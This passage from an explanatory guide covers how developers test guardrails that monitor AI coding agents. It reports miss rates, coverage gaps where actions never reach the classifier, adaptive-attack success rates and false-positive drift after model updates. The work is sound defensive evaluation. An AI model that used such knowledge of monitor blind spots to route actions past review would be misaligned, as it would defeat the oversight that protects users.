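6. Enforce the verdicts for a small share of users, and record how many switch the guardrail off.

Pal and colleagues follow a similar order at Uber. They edit a copy of the live policy and test it on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of production traffic. The copy then goes through a trial without enforcement, followed by a limited rollout. If the copy fails, the old policy stays in force.

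At each step, the tester should also record the cases the test could not run. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* sent the same cases through four places where a system can check an agent's actions. At one of them, a hook that runs before a coding agent's tool calls, 77% of the cases could not be tested, mostly because of how the test was set up. The results for the other 23% don't show how the hook would handle the untested cases. Generated cases also exposed a fault, missed by the written ones, in which the hook never consulted the policy.

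### A model report

Suppose a developer has tested a guardrail, here called Portcullis 2.1. The developer begins the report by defining a dangerous action as one that the user did not authorize and that changes or discloses something. The developer also explains that two people labeled each case from its observed effects, gives their agreement (kappa), and lists the test dates and the versions of the rules, classifier, harness and agent model.

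It can be hard to use the same software version for every test. *Permission Denied* used one version of Claude Code for its original tests, but Claude Opus 5 came out later and didn't work with that version. The researchers tested Opus 5 on a newer version and recorded the exception.

The main results for Portcullis are:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 62 of 20,000 (0.31%) | 0.24% to 0.40% | Random actions from volunteers' work, one per session |
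| Examined share | 240 of 300 (80%) | 70% to 88% | Agents' mistakes in 60 families of written scenarios |
| Miss rate of the whole guardrail | 84 of 300 (28%) | 20% to 37% | The same 300 actions |
| Miss rate for severe harms | 0 of 120 | Below 2.5% | 120 separate severe scenarios |
| Attack success, guardrail on | 6 of 40 goals (15%) | 7% to 29% | Up to 50 adaptive attempts per goal |
| Attack success, guardrail off | 22 of 40 goals (55%) | 40% to 69% | The same attacker and budget |

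According to the notes below the table, the attacker saw each verdict but not the rules, and spent $1,500 on model use. The developer had set a 3% limit for severe misses before the test, and the guardrail met it. Fuzzing with 30,000 inputs found four gaps, and the developer fixed three before these measurements. None of the 20,000 sampled actions falls into the remaining gap. The test suite detected 52 of 60 planted faults that loosened the policy and 27 of 40 that tightened it, so it is worse at catching new false blocks than new misses.

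The report also says users started 18% of sessions with the guardrail off. It gives no overall miss rate, because the developer hasn't measured how many dangerous actions occur in those sessions.

The examined share shows what to fix. Of the 84 misses, 60 never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier could prevent only the other 24. Having the classifier review more kinds of action would probably help more than making its threshold stricter. The 28% figure applies only to the suite's mix of scenarios.

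### When to measure again

A new agent model may make different mistakes or describe the same action differently, so both error rates can change even if the guardrail stays the same. New tools can lower the share of actions that are examined if no rule sends those tools' actions for review. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing the complete system after changes to tool policies, workflows or stored memory, because these can alter an agent's behavior even when the model is unchanged.

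Updating the language model inside a guardrail can also greatly change how often it flags harmless prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

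The AUROC, a common summary score, would not have revealed the problem. It is the chance that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. The update had shifted the classifier's scores relative to the threshold but barely changed their order. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. Measuring how many harmful prompts the classifier then catches requires labeled harmful examples.

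Developers need to rerun the whole suite after editing the rules, because a new exception can affect actions that its author never considered. Users' permissions can also change the miss rate, even without a new release. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the share of users with a rule allowing some shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, although auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. A developer can track the effect by running the suite with the most common sets of user permissions and reporting the share of actions the guardrail examines under each.

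The company that hosts a model may change it without changing its name. Running a small, fixed set of cases every week would help reveal such changes.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

To find out whether a new version is better, a tester should run both versions on the same cases at about the same time. Suppose the old version misses 51 of 300 dangerous actions (17%) and the new one misses 36 (12%). If each version had been tested on a different set of 300, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the new version might be no better.

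If both versions are tested on the same 300 cases, the tester can count the verdicts that changed. Suppose the new version catches 20 actions that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one caught. The interval for the improvement narrows to about 2 to 8 percentage points. By the exact form of McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur 0.4% of the time if changes in the two directions were equally likely.

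The same totals can come from 40 new catches and 25 new misses. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is much weaker. The tester would also have 25 new misses to investigate. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends reporting the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions, which is 8% in the first example and 22% in the second. It also recommends testing on both a lasting set of cases and a fresh one.

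The tester should make the same comparison on safe actions, where a new block is a loss. Gains and losses need separate counts because the same safeguard can cause both. In *AgentGuard*'s tests of whole tasks, reviewers found that the safety instructions prevented bad behavior in 129 of 300 runs and introduced it in 7. Comparing two sets of runs without the instructions would show how many such changes occur by chance.

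When only the guardrail has changed, replaying the same recorded actions through the old and new versions keeps chance variation in the agent's behavior out of the comparison. However, a replay can't show how the agent would respond when the new version blocks an action that the old one allowed.

Some developers may want to reject any version that does worse on even one case. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes such a check. It replays every stored case after a rule change, and improvements elsewhere cannot offset a large enough drop on one case. This approach makes sense for severe harms, but it requires repeated runs if verdicts vary. If each of 300 verdicts had a 1% chance of changing at random, rerunning an unchanged guardrail would produce at least one different verdict 95% of the time.

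A replay can also introduce errors. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) compared versions of a guardrail on 80,000 cases generated from templates. Two versions gave identical results, which shows only that they agree on cases like these. A third, which also monitored the rate of requests, flagged many harmless cases because the test sent about 250 per second. A tester who didn't know the cause might have rejected that version for false blocks that would rarely occur at normal speed.
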